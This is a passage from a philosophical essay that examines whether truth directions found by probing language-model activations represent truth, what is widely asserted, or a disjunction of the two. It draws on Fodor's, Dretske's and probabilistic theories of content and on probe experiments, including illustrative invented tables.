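How to read this table depends on how much of a law must be removed before the law fails. Suppose the law about truths fails as soon as one kind of truth stops causing firing. Removing c then breaks that law but not the law about assertion, while removing a breaks both. This favours "widely asserted". *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes a general objection of this kind to Fodor, arguing that the law supposed to fix the content relies partly on a mechanism of its own, which can be removed without breaking the other laws.

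Now suppose the law about truths fails only when every truth stops causing firing. Removing *a* breaks the law about assertion but leaves the sum, and nothing breaks the law about truths without also breaking the law about assertion. This asymmetry favours "true" over "widely asserted". But if we treat the law about "true or widely asserted" in the same way, it fails in exactly the same cases as the law about truths, so neither depends asymmetrically on the other and the original disjunction problem returns.

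If the model has no route c, removing components can't separate truth from assertion, because removing a or g breaks both laws and removing anything else breaks neither. Only a change in the facts, such as the redrawn borders, would break one law without breaking the other.

Retraining a model on altered text tests for dependence on the model's history, which the third condition excludes. Researchers used such retraining to make a truth direction fire for the claim about baking cakes at 450°F. This is evidence of a law linking assertion to firing, which is the first condition for the direction to mean "widely asserted", but it does not show that truths now cause firing only because of that law.

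Removing a component is also less likely than retraining to introduce a new law about what a truth direction responds to. Fodor's reply to the philosopher Ned Block shows why this is an advantage. Block pointed out that the letters "cow" could have meant "tree", in which case trees would cause people to write them and cows would not, so trees' power to cause them doesn't depend on cows. Fodor replied, in a passage that Mariano quotes, that Block had broken the law about cows and separately introduced a law about trees, so other things were no longer equal. Retraining could do the same to a truth direction by stopping it from responding to truths and making it respond to the tone of film reviews instead.

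Even so, removal experiments and other experiments on components would provide evidence about asymmetric dependence as Fodor understood it, but would not define it. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes him as holding that truths about lawful relations between properties are "deeper" than truths about what would happen to particular individuals if things were different. Fodor was also sure that we can know such a relation holds without having much idea which truths about individuals follow from it.

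### The verdict

For facts that a model can only have learned from its training text, the theory favours "widely asserted in that text" over "true" as the direction's content. The main reason is that the direction would still fire for the same statements if the facts changed but the text did not. This conclusion is tentative, because it depends on separating the facts from the text in this way, and because the same reasoning seems to favour "matches what the model has stored" over both. If the direction also fires for truths the model works out for itself, the case for "true" is stronger, but the theory may then be unable to exclude "true or widely asserted".

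Philosophers disagree about whether any theory of this sort can do better. Frances Egan, commenting on the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no existing naturalistic account picks out contents as determinate as those we take mental representations to have. She argues that any natural relation between a thought and cows also holds between the thought and stages in the lives of cows. Cohen makes the same objection to Fodor using aardvarks and their undetached parts, since no possible situation contains one without the other. Unlike these pairs, truth and assertion do occur separately in practice, so a theory could fail on Egan's examples and still distinguish truth from assertion.

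Fodor also offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary. A truth direction that doesn't meet them for any candidate may still represent something, but we would need another theory to determine what.

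## Whether the content concerns the world or the text about it

"Widely asserted" did well on Fodor's theory because assertion is a causal step between the facts and the firing. Such intermediate steps are a problem for every causal theory. A dog causes someone's dog-state through light and a pattern on the retina, and the distality problem is to explain why the state represents the dog and not one of those steps. For hearing a dog, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the sound, the vibrating eardrum and a small bone of the inner ear as possible contents. Considering only normal conditions may rule out distant foxes, but it doesn't rule out the retinal pattern, because dogs also produce that pattern in good light.

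Roche and Sober distinguish the two problems by how the rival contents are connected. "Dog" entails "dog or distant fox", and both hold at the same moment. A dog's presence comes before a retinal pattern in one causal chain, and either can occur without the other.

"Widely asserted" raises both the disjunction problem and the problem of which cause in a chain a representation is about. When a model has learned where Paris is from what people wrote, their assertions are an intermediate cause between the fact and the truth direction's activation. Widespread assertion of a falsehood can also activate the direction, even though no corresponding fact started the chain. A theory that ruled out "true or widely asserted" as the content would therefore still have to rule out "widely asserted" alone.

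### A bacterium with a magnet

Dretske took up the distality problem in "Misrepresentation" (1986), using certain marine bacteria as his example. They contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up and die.

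The bacterium's magnetic state has misrepresented something if it represents the direction of oxygen-free water. But if it represents the direction of the local magnetic field, it is correct and the bacterium is just unlucky. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple creature could determine which of these the state represents. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, quotes his conclusion that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

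Under a theory based on use, the magnets could represent oxygen-free water, because that is what the bacterium needs. This is harder to defend under a causal theory because, as DeLancey points out in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, oxygen doesn't cause the magnets to point in any direction.

Dretske didn't discuss language models, but a model that could only recall what it had read would be in much the same position as the bacterium. The facts correspond to the oxygen-free water, the text to the magnetic field, and the documents that researchers planted about baking cakes at 450°F to the bar magnet. When the direction fires for the cake claim, that is an error if the direction represents truth, but not if it represents what the documents assert. With only one route from the facts to the firing, Dretske would see no principled way to choose between these interpretations.

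### Several routes to one state

More complex animals can detect the same thing in more than one way, which Dretske thought could settle the matter. Garson illustrates the argument with a kangaroo rat that can see or hear a rattlesnake:

1. The snake produces an image in the rat's eye or a sound in its ear. Either is enough to produce a certain state R in its brain.
2. R doesn't represent the image, because the sound produces it equally well. For the same reason, it doesn't represent the sound.
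3. Both the image and the sound come from the snake, so R represents the snake.
4. Someone might reply that R represents "image or sound". But the rat can learn, and a smell may later produce R as well. "Image or sound" would then no longer fit, while "snake" still would.

The fourth step is needed because the first three still allow the content to be a disjunction of signs. It assumes that R represents the same thing before and after the rat learns about the smell.

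A critic could reply that the content grows with each new sign the animal learns. Garson answers that no mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to a particular list of signs. The common mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever signs the animal has learned. This answer may concede too much, because the content could then be "a sign the animal has learned", which stays the same as the list grows and still concerns the animal's senses rather than the snake.

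Peter Schulte proposes a different solution based on perceptual constancy. A sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although very different amounts of light reach the eye. Since many patterns of stimulation produce the same state, no single pattern is its content. To exclude a long disjunction of patterns, Schulte adds that a state represents its least disjunctive normal cause. Garson objects that this only stipulates the desired answer, whereas Dretske appeals to a fact about what some animals can learn.

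Neander holds that a toad represents the worm in front of it, not the worm-shaped pattern on its retina. The pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the pattern, because the toad may be looking elsewhere. The same rule favors "true" over "asserted" as the content of a truth direction in the case of Kirkby Underwood. Reliable text that places the village in Lincolnshire carries information about the village, but the village's location doesn't guarantee that anyone wrote about it. The advantage disappears for popular falsehoods, because the text that repeats them carries no such information.

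Schulte thinks Neander's rule can also select a cause that is too distant to be the content. Suppose that insects turned red whenever they ate potassium, and that toads evolved to catch red insects because they needed potassium. The rule would allow a toad's perceptual state to represent potassium, although Neander holds that such states represent only surface features.

A further limitation of Dretske's argument matters more for language models than any of these. Several routes rule out an intermediate step as the content only if at least one route avoids that step. Ten ways of learning where Paris is would not rule out "asserted in the training text" if all ten were kinds of text. A single route that avoids assertion would support "true" as the content better than any number of routes that pass through it.

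### Recall, calculation and other languages

Researchers usually find truth directions with statements about cities and similar subjects, so there is plenty of evidence that these directions respond to recalled facts. However, what a model recalls depends on what people wrote, so the content of a truth direction could still be "asserted in the training text".

Calculation could avoid this step. Marks and Tegmark came close to testing this when they successfully applied probes trained on number comparisons to Spanish translations, since a model probably has to work out the comparisons and recall the translations. But comparing two numbers takes very little calculation, and the direction for "smaller than" pointed the other way.

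The sums in Poulis and colleagues' datasets give limited help in deciding whether a truth direction's content concerns the world or the text about it. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, so most of their sums have probably appeared in print many times. If calculation affects truth directions only in later layers, as the datasets may indicate, a direction from an early layer can be reached by fewer routes, and on Dretske's argument its content may be less definite.

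Researchers could test calculation properly by fitting a direction on statements about cities and applying it to eleven-digit sums that the model can complete correctly. Half of the sums should have one wrong digit. If the direction fired only for the correct sums, this would show that it can respond to truth without anyone having asserted the particular result.

Other languages provide further routes, but they help less with this question. Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words were in English, so they don't show how a direction responds to Spanish sentences. If a direction found with English sentences also fires for the same truths in Welsh, that would exclude "often asserted in English", just as the rattle excludes the image of the snake, but it would not exclude "often asserted in some language". A fact that the model had read only in Welsh would be a good test of whether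 it can recall in one language what it learned in another, but the model would still have learned that fact from someone's assertion.

Some models learn from images as well as text, and such a model might detect from an aerial photograph that a village lies north of a lake. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how these models can learn by matching images to captions, so what people write can still affect how a model interprets an image. They also argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world.

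Dretske's fourth step also requires that the system can learn new signs, which language models can do. But a rat learns signs of snakes because snakes are dangerous, whereas training to predict text rewards a model for learning signs of what writers assert. The argument from learning therefore favours "true" as the content only if the facts, and not just the text, affect which signs the model learns, as they may when training rewards correct calculations.

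### Premises in the prompt

A model can also infer a statement from premises in its prompt. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of inference in Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b, one of them instruction-tuned. All four models are small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

They used two kinds of material. The first was school science questions, with facts that bear on the answer. For example, New York is in the northern hemisphere, where December falls in winter, and these facts support "December" as the answer to when New York has its shortest days. The second was descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis "The children are wet." They labelled each premise and hypothesis in the prompt by adding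 "is correct" or "is incorrect" after it.

The probe gave one probability, p⁺, to the hypothesis marked correct, and another, p⁻, to the same hypothesis marked incorrect. The study combined them as

p(h) = ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)

For example, if p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.4, the hypothesis gets 0.7. Schouten and colleagues found some directions from the difference of means, some by logistic regression, and some by methods that need no truth labels. They fitted each kind twice, once on hypotheses without premises and once on hypotheses with premises marked correct.

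The directions found without premises bear most closely on Dretske's argument, because their response to premises can't be a product of the fitting. For Llama2-7b, with the difference of means and the layer where the probe was most accurate, the average probabilities were:

| The premises… | …and the prompt marks them | Science answers | Picture descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| support the hypothesis | correct | 0.71 | 0.60 |
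| support the hypothesis | incorrect | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| contradict the hypothesis | incorrect | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| contradict the hypothesis | correct | 0.31 | 0.39 |

With the science questions, changing the premises' label from "correct" to "incorrect" moved the hypothesis considerably along the direction. The content of the premises and the hypothesis stayed the same, so the shift must have come from how the prompt labelled the premises. With the pictures, changing the label made almost no difference.

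#### The consistency scores

Schouten and colleagues wanted to know whether the probes responded to premises in a coherent way. They first measured how much a premise q changes the probability of a hypothesis h when the prompt marks it correct:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

One score adds up the changes that went in the wrong direction, such as when a supporting premise makes a hypothesis less probable. The others don't depend on the right answer. Two replace the premise with something that should have no effect, either random letters or an unrelated sentence, and divide the size of the resulting change by the size of PE. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 alone, 0.7 after the real premise and 0.6 after random letters. The score for random letters is then 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, whereas a perfectly consistent probe would score 0.

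On the science questions, the direction in the table above scored 0.68 for random letters and 0.79 for unrelated sentences. On the pictures it scored 0.99 and 1.10, so irrelevant text typically moved the probe about as far as the real premise did. Fitting the direction with premises present lowered all four scores, but only to between 0.51 and 0.73. Llama2-13b wasn't consistently better than the smaller model.

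These scores ignore the direction of the change, so irrelevant text may push some hypotheses up and others down, with no overall trend. The real premises did produce an overall trend on the science questions. Still, random letters affect neither whether a hypothesis is true nor how many people assert it, so these shifts are errors whichever of the two the truth direction represents. An overseer who sees the direction's firing change after new text enters the prompt can't assume the model has inferred anything from that text.

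The last two scores measure departures from two consistent ways of treating premises that the prompt marks incorrect. A model that follows the label should not assign a hypothesis a higher probability when a supporting premise is marked incorrect, while one that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true should ignore the label. The two scores can't both be zero. On the science questions the direction was closer to the first pattern (0.20 against 1.28), and on the pictures it was somewhat closer to the second (0.67 against 0.96).

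The second pattern is hard to interpret here as reliance on the model's own view, because a model without access to a picture has no view about whether it shows four children in water. More likely, the direction was partly responding to associations between words, such as "water" and "wet". The picture data is also flawed because the answer can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone, as Schouten and colleagues acknowledge. One kind of probe was 63 per cent accurate on this data without responding to the premises.

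In OLMo-7b, training to follow instructions made the later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation.

#### Moving the premises

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the direction plays a part in inference by intervening on Llama2-13b. They took premises that the prompt marked correct and, at layers 8 to 14, moved their activations along the direction towards "false". They then measured the later hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premises supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and those they contradicted became more probable. Directions from logistic regression had a smaller effect than the others.

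A premise's position along the direction therefore partly determines the hypothesis's position. Schouten and colleagues conclude that these directions are among the causal links in the model's inference. This supports a second route better than the probabilities alone do, since a mere association between "water" and "wet" wouldn't obviously depend on the premise's position along a truth direction.

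Inference rules out some candidate contents. Nobody asserted that the children in the picture are wet, so a direction that activates for this claim because of the premise doesn't simply represent "asserted". But the inference starts from the prompt's statements, and would do so even if they were false. The content "asserted, or supported by what someone has asserted" would fit both inference and recall.

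False premises can make the direction give wrong results, but this is only weak evidence against interpreting its content as "true". People who trust a dishonest guide to a city form false beliefs, but those beliefs are still about the city.

### What probabilities can settle

Researchers usually describe a truth direction by statistics such as accuracy, so it would be convenient if these statistics determined its content. Roche and Sober examine what they call purely probabilistic causal theories, which use only probabilities to choose a state's content from a given list of its possible causes.

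They consider eight basic theories. In the table, B means that the state occurs and X is a possible content:

| The state represents X if and only if… | Can solve the disjunction problem | Can solve the distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| P(X given B) = 1 | no | no |
| P(B given X) = 1 | yes | no |
| B raises the probability of X | yes | no |
| X raises the probability of B | yes | no |
| P(X given B) is higher than for any rival | no | yes |
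| P(B given X) is higher than for any rival | yes | no |
| B raises the probability of X by more than that of any rival | yes | no |
| X raises the probability of B by more than any rival does | yes | no |

The third and fourth theories are equivalent, which leaves seven. Joining two or more of the seven with "and" gives 120 hybrids, and joining them with "or" gives another 120. Roche and Sober's "hard problem" is to solve both problems, and none of the eight theories or 240 hybrids can do it.

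These theories fail even a lenient test, which counts a theory as able to solve a problem if it gives the right answer for at least one set of probabilities, however unrealistic. For example, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) note in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that a theory easily allows for error if it says that a state represents whatever it is positively correlated with. But a firing is positively correlated with every step in the chain that leads to it, so on this theory the same state would represent both the text and the fact.

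#### Why the nearer cause usually wins

Suppose that a fact can affect the direction only by way of the text. Once we know whether the text asserts a statement, learning whether the statement is true tells us nothing more about whether the direction will fire. (Statisticians say that assertion "screens off" truth from firing.) Write T for true, A for asserted and F for firing. Then

P(F given T) = P(A given T) × P(F given A) + P(not A given T) × P(F given not A)

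The probability that the direction fires for a true statement is a weighted average of its firing rates for asserted and unasserted statements. If the direction fires more often for asserted statements, and some truths are unasserted, this average must be lower than the probability that it fires for an asserted statement. Any theory that defines the direction's content as the condition under which firing is most probable therefore implies that the content is assertion rather than truth.

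Some invented figures show the effect. The direction fires for 90 per cent of asserted statements and 10 per cent of the others, whether or not they are true:

| Kind of statement | Number | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| true, asserted | 380 | 342 |
| false, asserted | 20 | 18 |
| true, not asserted | 240 | 24 |
| false, not asserted | 360 | 36 |

The direction fires for 90 per cent of asserted statements but only 59 per cent of true ones. When it fires, the probability that a statement is asserted rises from 40 to 86 per cent, while the probability that it is true rises only from 62 to 87 per cent. Accuracy isn't one of Roche and Sober's theories, but it also favours assertion, since the direction correctly sorts 90 per cent of statements by whether they are asserted and 69 per cent by whether they are true.

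Only the rule that selects the most probable content given a firing favours truth over assertion, because 366 of the 420 firings are for truths and 360 are for asserted statements. The difference arises because the direction fires for 24 unasserted truths and only 18 asserted falsehoods. If the researcher had included 40 popular falsehoods instead of 20, the same rule would have favoured assertion. As with the earlier invented table, the rule ranks the disjunction "true or asserted" above either content alone, since the disjunction covers 384 of the firings.

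The calculation changes if the model can also work out 200 of the 240 unasserted truths, and the direction fires for 90 per cent of those too. Assertion then no longer screens off truth, and a firing raises the probability of truth by 29 percentage points and that of assertion by only 22. This is Dretske's second step, expressed in probabilities. But a firing raises the probability of "asserted or worked out by the model" by 33 points, so the rule of the greatest rise selects this broader content, which is the disjunction of signs that Dretske needed learning to exclude.

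#### The theory that passes, and its cost

Roche and Sober also tried replacing the measures in these theories with the standard correlation coefficient and with mutual information. Both versions could solve the disjunction problem, and both failed on distality. They then found a theory that passes both tests. It chooses the content with the largest value of

P(X given B)² − P(X)²

They do not recommend it. They see no reason to square the probabilities rather than, say, cube them. The theory also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which both the right cause and the wrong one make the state more likely.

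Truth directions may well fall under that stricter version. In the earlier invented table, the direction fired for 53 per cent of all statements and 60 per cent of popular falsehoods, so being a popular falsehood made firing more likely. The formula gives a higher value for "true or widely believed" (0.57) than for "true" (0.47), so it selects the disjunction.

A theory can do better if it uses more than probabilities. In Dan Lloyd's theory, a state's content is the most probable cause given that state, but only natural events are candidates, which excludes arbitrary disjunctions. Lloyd also requires several channels to agree. His imaginary creature Squint moves forward only when two light sensors fire at once, so a fault in one sensor isn't enough to mislead it. In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) argues that Lloyd's conditions are too weak and give some states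 the wrong contents.

A truth direction seems not to meet the requirement of agreement, since it can fire from recall alone. Even without that requirement, ruling out disjunctions wouldn't rule out "asserted", which is about as natural a property as "true". The choice between them under Lloyd's rule would then depend on which is more probable when the direction fires, and in the invented example that depended on how many popular falsehoods the researcher had included.

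Roche and Sober don't claim that every purely probabilistic theory must fail, and they think the approach deserves further work. But their result undermines a common reading of probe statistics, because high accuracy or mutual information can't show by itself that a direction represents facts rather than the text that reports them. Researchers also need to know how each statement could have affected the model. For instance, if a direction reliably separates correct from incorrect eleven-digit sums, the explanation can't be that someone had asserted those results. The closest alternative to "true" would then involve a step inside the model, such as "agrees with the model's own calculation". To separate those two interpretations, researchers would need sums that the model gets wrong. But the direction would presumably be active for the model's wrong answers in either case, whether it represented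 the truth and was mistaken or represented the calculation and was correct.

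## Whether a belief-like representation must be able to be wrong

A direction with the content "agrees with the model's own calculation" would rarely be wrong about a sum, because it would only have to match the result the model had just calculated. Philosophers generally expect a representation to be capable of error. Harding makes this a criterion for deciding whether a model's activations represent something, but others think the criterion adds nothing or that the requirement should be applied elsewhere.

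### Correcting a state to see what happens

Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

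The third criterion is meant to help explain failures. In one of her invented examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation assumes that a state of the model can be wrong about the word. If the model's activations carried no information about parts of speech, they would fail to represent the word's part of speech at all, rather than misrepresent it.

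To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher alters an activation so that it carries less of that information and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If removing the information about grammatical number brings both to 50 per cent, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, the output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with number.

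The test for misrepresentation repairs the activation instead:

1. Train several probes for the property, to stand in for the later layers, since nobody knows exactly how those layers read the activation.
2. Change the activation so that every probe's answer moves closer to the correct label.
3. Check that probes for other properties still give roughly the same answers as before.
4. See whether the model's output improves in the expected way. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the property.

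Harding measures closeness in the second step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a statement that is definitely true or definitely false, it reduces to

D = −log₂ q

where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Her examples concern grammar and gender, but the test carries over to truth. Suppose two probes give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that "People use only ten per cent of their brains" is true. They give the correct label, "false", only 0.1 and 0.2, so D is 3.3 bits for one and 2.3 for the other. If the researcher moves the activation until the probes give "false" 0.7 and 0.6, D falls to 0.5 and 0.7, which satisfies the second step.

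The third step matters a great deal for truth directions. Suppose the direction represents popularity, and the model tends to repeat popular claims. Moving the activation along the direction would then make the model's answers more accurate, even though the state had correctly represented a false claim as popular. A probe for popularity would reveal this, because its output would change too, but only if the researcher had thought to train one.

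Sometimes no change to the activations will alter one property without altering the other, and Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which one the activations represent. In the study of historical characters, the truth direction was orthogonal to the direction for what the characters believed, so moving an activation along one would not change the output of a linear probe for the other. "True" and "true or widely believed" may be harder to separate, because probes trained for them on ordinary datasets would be almost identical.

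The fourth step makes the result depend on the task. If the model is answering questions for neuroscientists, moving its activation for the brain claim towards "false" should improve its answers. If it is predicting text in which 70 per cent of writers repeat the myth, the same change would make its predictions worse, and the activation would not count as misrepresenting the claim. Harding accepts that, on her account, representation is relative to a task. This is awkward for a truth direction, because the claim is false whatever task the model is performing.

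### Whether the criterion is needed

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the state should roughly obey logic and probability, treat rewordings of a claim alike, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
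- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way that one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

They consider a separate condition about misrepresentation redundant. A model that represents truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value, and testing for use already involves causing such errors. In their illustration, a researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and sees whether the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain.

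This is convincing if the state represents truth, but whether it does is the question here. A state could score well on accuracy and use while having the content "whatever makes this direction fire", in which case it could never be wrong. The possibility of error comes from taking truth as the content. Herrmann and Levinstein could answer that they define accuracy relative to the truth, so anyone who applies their conditions has already chosen a standard that the state can fail to meet. That suits their purpose of finding something that can usefully play the role of belief, but it doesn't explain why truth is the right standard for a particular direction.

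Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves out misrepresentation for another reason. On this account, a state of a system represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman presents these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

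Yetman argues against the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if he lines up its compass rose the wrong way round. Another driver, whose map is right only about the highways, does perfectly well by staying on them. Whether a representation leads to success or failure depends on how the system uses it, so neither correctness nor error explains the outcome alone. Yetman adds that nobody can know something false, yet we would not want to conclude from this that knowledge isn't representational.

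In the first version of her paper, Harding claimed that misrepresentation is precisely what explains a model's failure on a given input. The revised version calls it one source of failure and grants that misrepresentation doesn't always make performance worse, which is consistent with both drivers. The highway map example also assumes that maps can be wrong, since it works only if the map is wrong about the side streets. But the example does expose a flaw in the test. Correcting the side streets would not improve a journey along the highways, so the test would miss errors that are plainly on the map.

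The point about knowledge seems weaker. Knowledge can't be false, but the state in which someone knows that Paris is in France would have been a false belief if Paris had been somewhere else.

Yetman's conditions are sufficient for representation, so a state that meets them for two features represents both. The conditions exclude features that make no difference to behaviour, such as the kind of ink available where the map was printed. But a language model writes about both popular opinion and facts, and it might rely on the same direction for both. If so, when the direction fired for the brain claim, it would correctly represent the claim as popular and incorrectly represent it as true.

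In a brief comment on Harding's criteria, Chalmers applies the requirement to theories of content instead of states. He treats information and use as principles that help determine what a state represents, and holds that an adequate theory of content must allow for misrepresentation. Fodor used the requirement in this way against the theory that a state represents whatever caused it.

The requirement that a representation can be wrong seems to belong on the theory of content, because whether a state can be wrong depends on its content, and the theory assigns that content. But the requirement is easy to meet. Even the theory that a state represents whatever it is positively correlated with allows for error, as Sober, Shapiro and Roche pointed out. The requirement also gives a researcher with one direction and one probe nothing to measure, whereas Harding's test, despite its faults, gives them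 something.

### Which firings count as errors

Suppose a truth direction fires for "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." The firing is a mistake whether the direction's content is "true" or "true or widely believed", because the claim is neither true nor widely believed. The disjunction therefore meets Harding's third criterion. It could also pass her test, since changing the activation so that the direction no longer fires should improve what the model writes about Denver.

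The requirement that a belief-like representation be able to be wrong excludes only contents that everything must satisfy, such as "true or false". Even a very long disjunction meets it. We could add every stray falsehood for which a direction has ever fired, so that the content became "true, or widely believed, or the claim that Denver is in Vietnam", and so on. Every past firing would then be correct, but a firing tomorrow for "The city of Lima is in Norway" would be a mistake. The disjunction therefore passes, because the requirement is only that error be possible in principle.

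So the choice of content affects which firings count as errors and how many false beliefs we attribute to the model. In the invented example with 1,000 statements, 80 firings are errors if the content is "true", but only 20 are errors if it is "true or widely believed".

The comparison also depends on whether the direction represents anything when it doesn't fire. It failed to fire on 50 true statements and on 90 statements that were true or widely believed. If not firing represents a statement as lacking the property, these misses are also errors, and the totals rise from 80 to 130 for "true" and from 20 to 110 for the disjunction. If it represents nothing, the totals don't change. We can't tell which interpretation is right from a probe with one threshold.

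The difference would matter to a developer who retrained the model so that the direction no longer fired for any of the 60 popular falsehoods that had set it off. The retraining would have removed 60 errors if the direction represents truth, but introduced 60 new ones if it represents the disjunction and not firing counts as a denial.

### Errors that repeat

A state misrepresents reliably when it is wrong in the same cases every time. If a clock is always ten minutes fast, anyone who knows this can still use it to tell the time, because a reading of 3.10 carries the information that it is 3.00. The clock is wrong only because people have agreed on what the numbers mean. No such agreement exists for a state of a brain or a language model, so on a theory that relies on correlation alone, a sufficiently regular error counts as a correct representation of something else.

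Popular falsehoods may be a case of this kind. Someone who takes a distant fox for a dog can walk closer and look again. A model with fixed weights has no obvious equivalent for the claim about the brain, because the same calculation on the same text produces essentially the same activation. But this is true of all the model's errors, including any about Denver, so we can't learn whether the model has a settled view by entering a sentence twice.

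Rewording the claim ("Ninety per cent of the human brain goes unused") and placing it in different prompts would be more informative. Chalmers suggests that consistently giving the same wrong answer points to a false belief, whereas a model whose answer varies with the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He is discussing a model's answers, but the distinction also applies to a direction's firings.

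However, we cannot tell from stability which content is right. The more regularly a direction fires for popular falsehoods, the more it looks like a set of firm false beliefs, but the better "true or widely believed" fits it too. If it fired for 60 out of 100 popular falsehoods, as in the invented example, it would not reliably misrepresent them as a class, although it might reliably misrepresent some of them, most likely those that writers seldom debunk.

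Looking at what follows from a myth might help. If people used only a tenth of their brains, a surgeon could presumably remove most of a healthy person's brain without harm. Hardly anyone believes that. If a direction fired for this consequence in models where it also fired for the myth, but not in other models, popularity could not explain the firing. More likely, the model would be reasoning from the myth as it would from a truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition would lead us to expect of a belief. A failure to fire would show less, because people who believe the myth don't usually draw this conclusion either.

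Some reliable errors are also harmless. People can hold false beliefs all their lives without harm, and a model that represents the myth as true may predict text better as a result. Harding's test would not detect such an error if the task were prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model represents truth poorly and this doesn't affect its performance, it is not worthwhile for interpreters to call those representations beliefs. They mean a representation that is poor in general, so they can still accept isolated harmless errors in a mostly accurate one.

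### Charity and purposes

Principles of interpretation, such as Davidson's principle of charity, might settle which content a direction has when the pattern of its firings does not. Taken as a whole, Davidson's charity seems to favour "true" in the invented example. A rule of making the subject right as often as possible would favour "true or widely believed", but Davidson also held that beliefs must largely cohere, and that isolated states which don't fit together are not beliefs. A direction with the disjunctive content could be correct in firing for both a popular falsehood and its negation, which do not cohere.

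David Lewis's version is more useful for popular falsehoods, because it gives a positive reason to attribute mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein report that he advised interpreters to ascribe even "those errors which we think we would have made" with the subject's evidence and training. Someone who had just read 40,000 documents giving the wrong temperature for baking cakes would probably believe them. By Lewis's advice, a model trained on those documents has a false belief about cakes rather than a true one about which claims appear in documents. Nobody would conclude from ordinary text that Denver is in Vietnam, so if the truth direction fires for that claim, there must be another explanation, such as interference from the wording.

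The claim about the brain lies in between. A person who had read all of the model's training text would have seen both the myth and its corrections, and perhaps should have believed the corrections. Herrmann and Levinstein reject reasonableness as a standard partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. They also point out that true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success.

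Their own account involves the interpreter in another way, because it requires a belief-like representation to be useful to people who want to understand the model. This is largely why they ask for uniformity. If we needed a new probe to read the model's view on each new subject, and could not predict where to look, the model might still track the truth somehow, but saying that it had a representation of truth would not help us. How uniform a state is also depends on the available methods, so a better way of reading activations could make a state count as more belief-like without any change in the model.

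One could go further and let the interpreter's purposes decide the content. An overseer looking for factual errors would want to read the direction as "true". A polling company using the model to predict survey answers might do better to read it as "widely believed". If the direction fired for the brain claim, that would then be a mistake on the overseer's reading but correct on the company's.

A less drastic view is that the content is indeterminate. If nothing decides between "true", "widely believed" and the disjunction, a firing for "The city of Paris is in France" is still correct and one for "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is still a mistake, because all three give the same result in each case. Only firings on which the three give different results, such as those for the brain claim or for Kirkby Underwood, are neither definitely correct nor definitely mistaken. This verdict is the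 same for everyone, and an overseer can still interpret many firings clearly. The view isn't unusual either, since Chalmers notes that theories of content based on use often leave indeterminacies.

### The realist's answer

A realist about content holds that what a state represents is a fact about the system and its surroundings, whatever anyone wants to use it for. On this view, the polling company has confused what a state represents with what people can learn from it. Someone can use a barometer to guess whether the beach will be crowded, but the barometer doesn't represent the crowd. Similarly, an overseer who takes the direction to mean "true" can accept that it carries information about popularity if the company's predictions succeed.

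The realist can also object that purposes have content too. If the overseer's purposes determine what the direction represents, its content is derived, like the meaning of a stop sign. Some people may accept derived content for language models, but they can't explain the overseer's own thoughts in the same way without appealing to another interpreter, whose thoughts would also need explaining.

Realism doesn't require every state to have a determinate content. Dretske accepted that the magnetic bacterium's state had none, and a realist can say the same about a truth direction. The realist denies only that an interpreter's purposes can give such a state a determinate content.

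The defender of usefulness can reply that a realist who thinks there is an answer must say which fact determines it, and Dretske's and Fodor's theories identify different facts. This disagreement doesn't show that there is no such fact, but until it is resolved, the realist gives an overseer no more guidance than someone who thinks the content is indeterminate.

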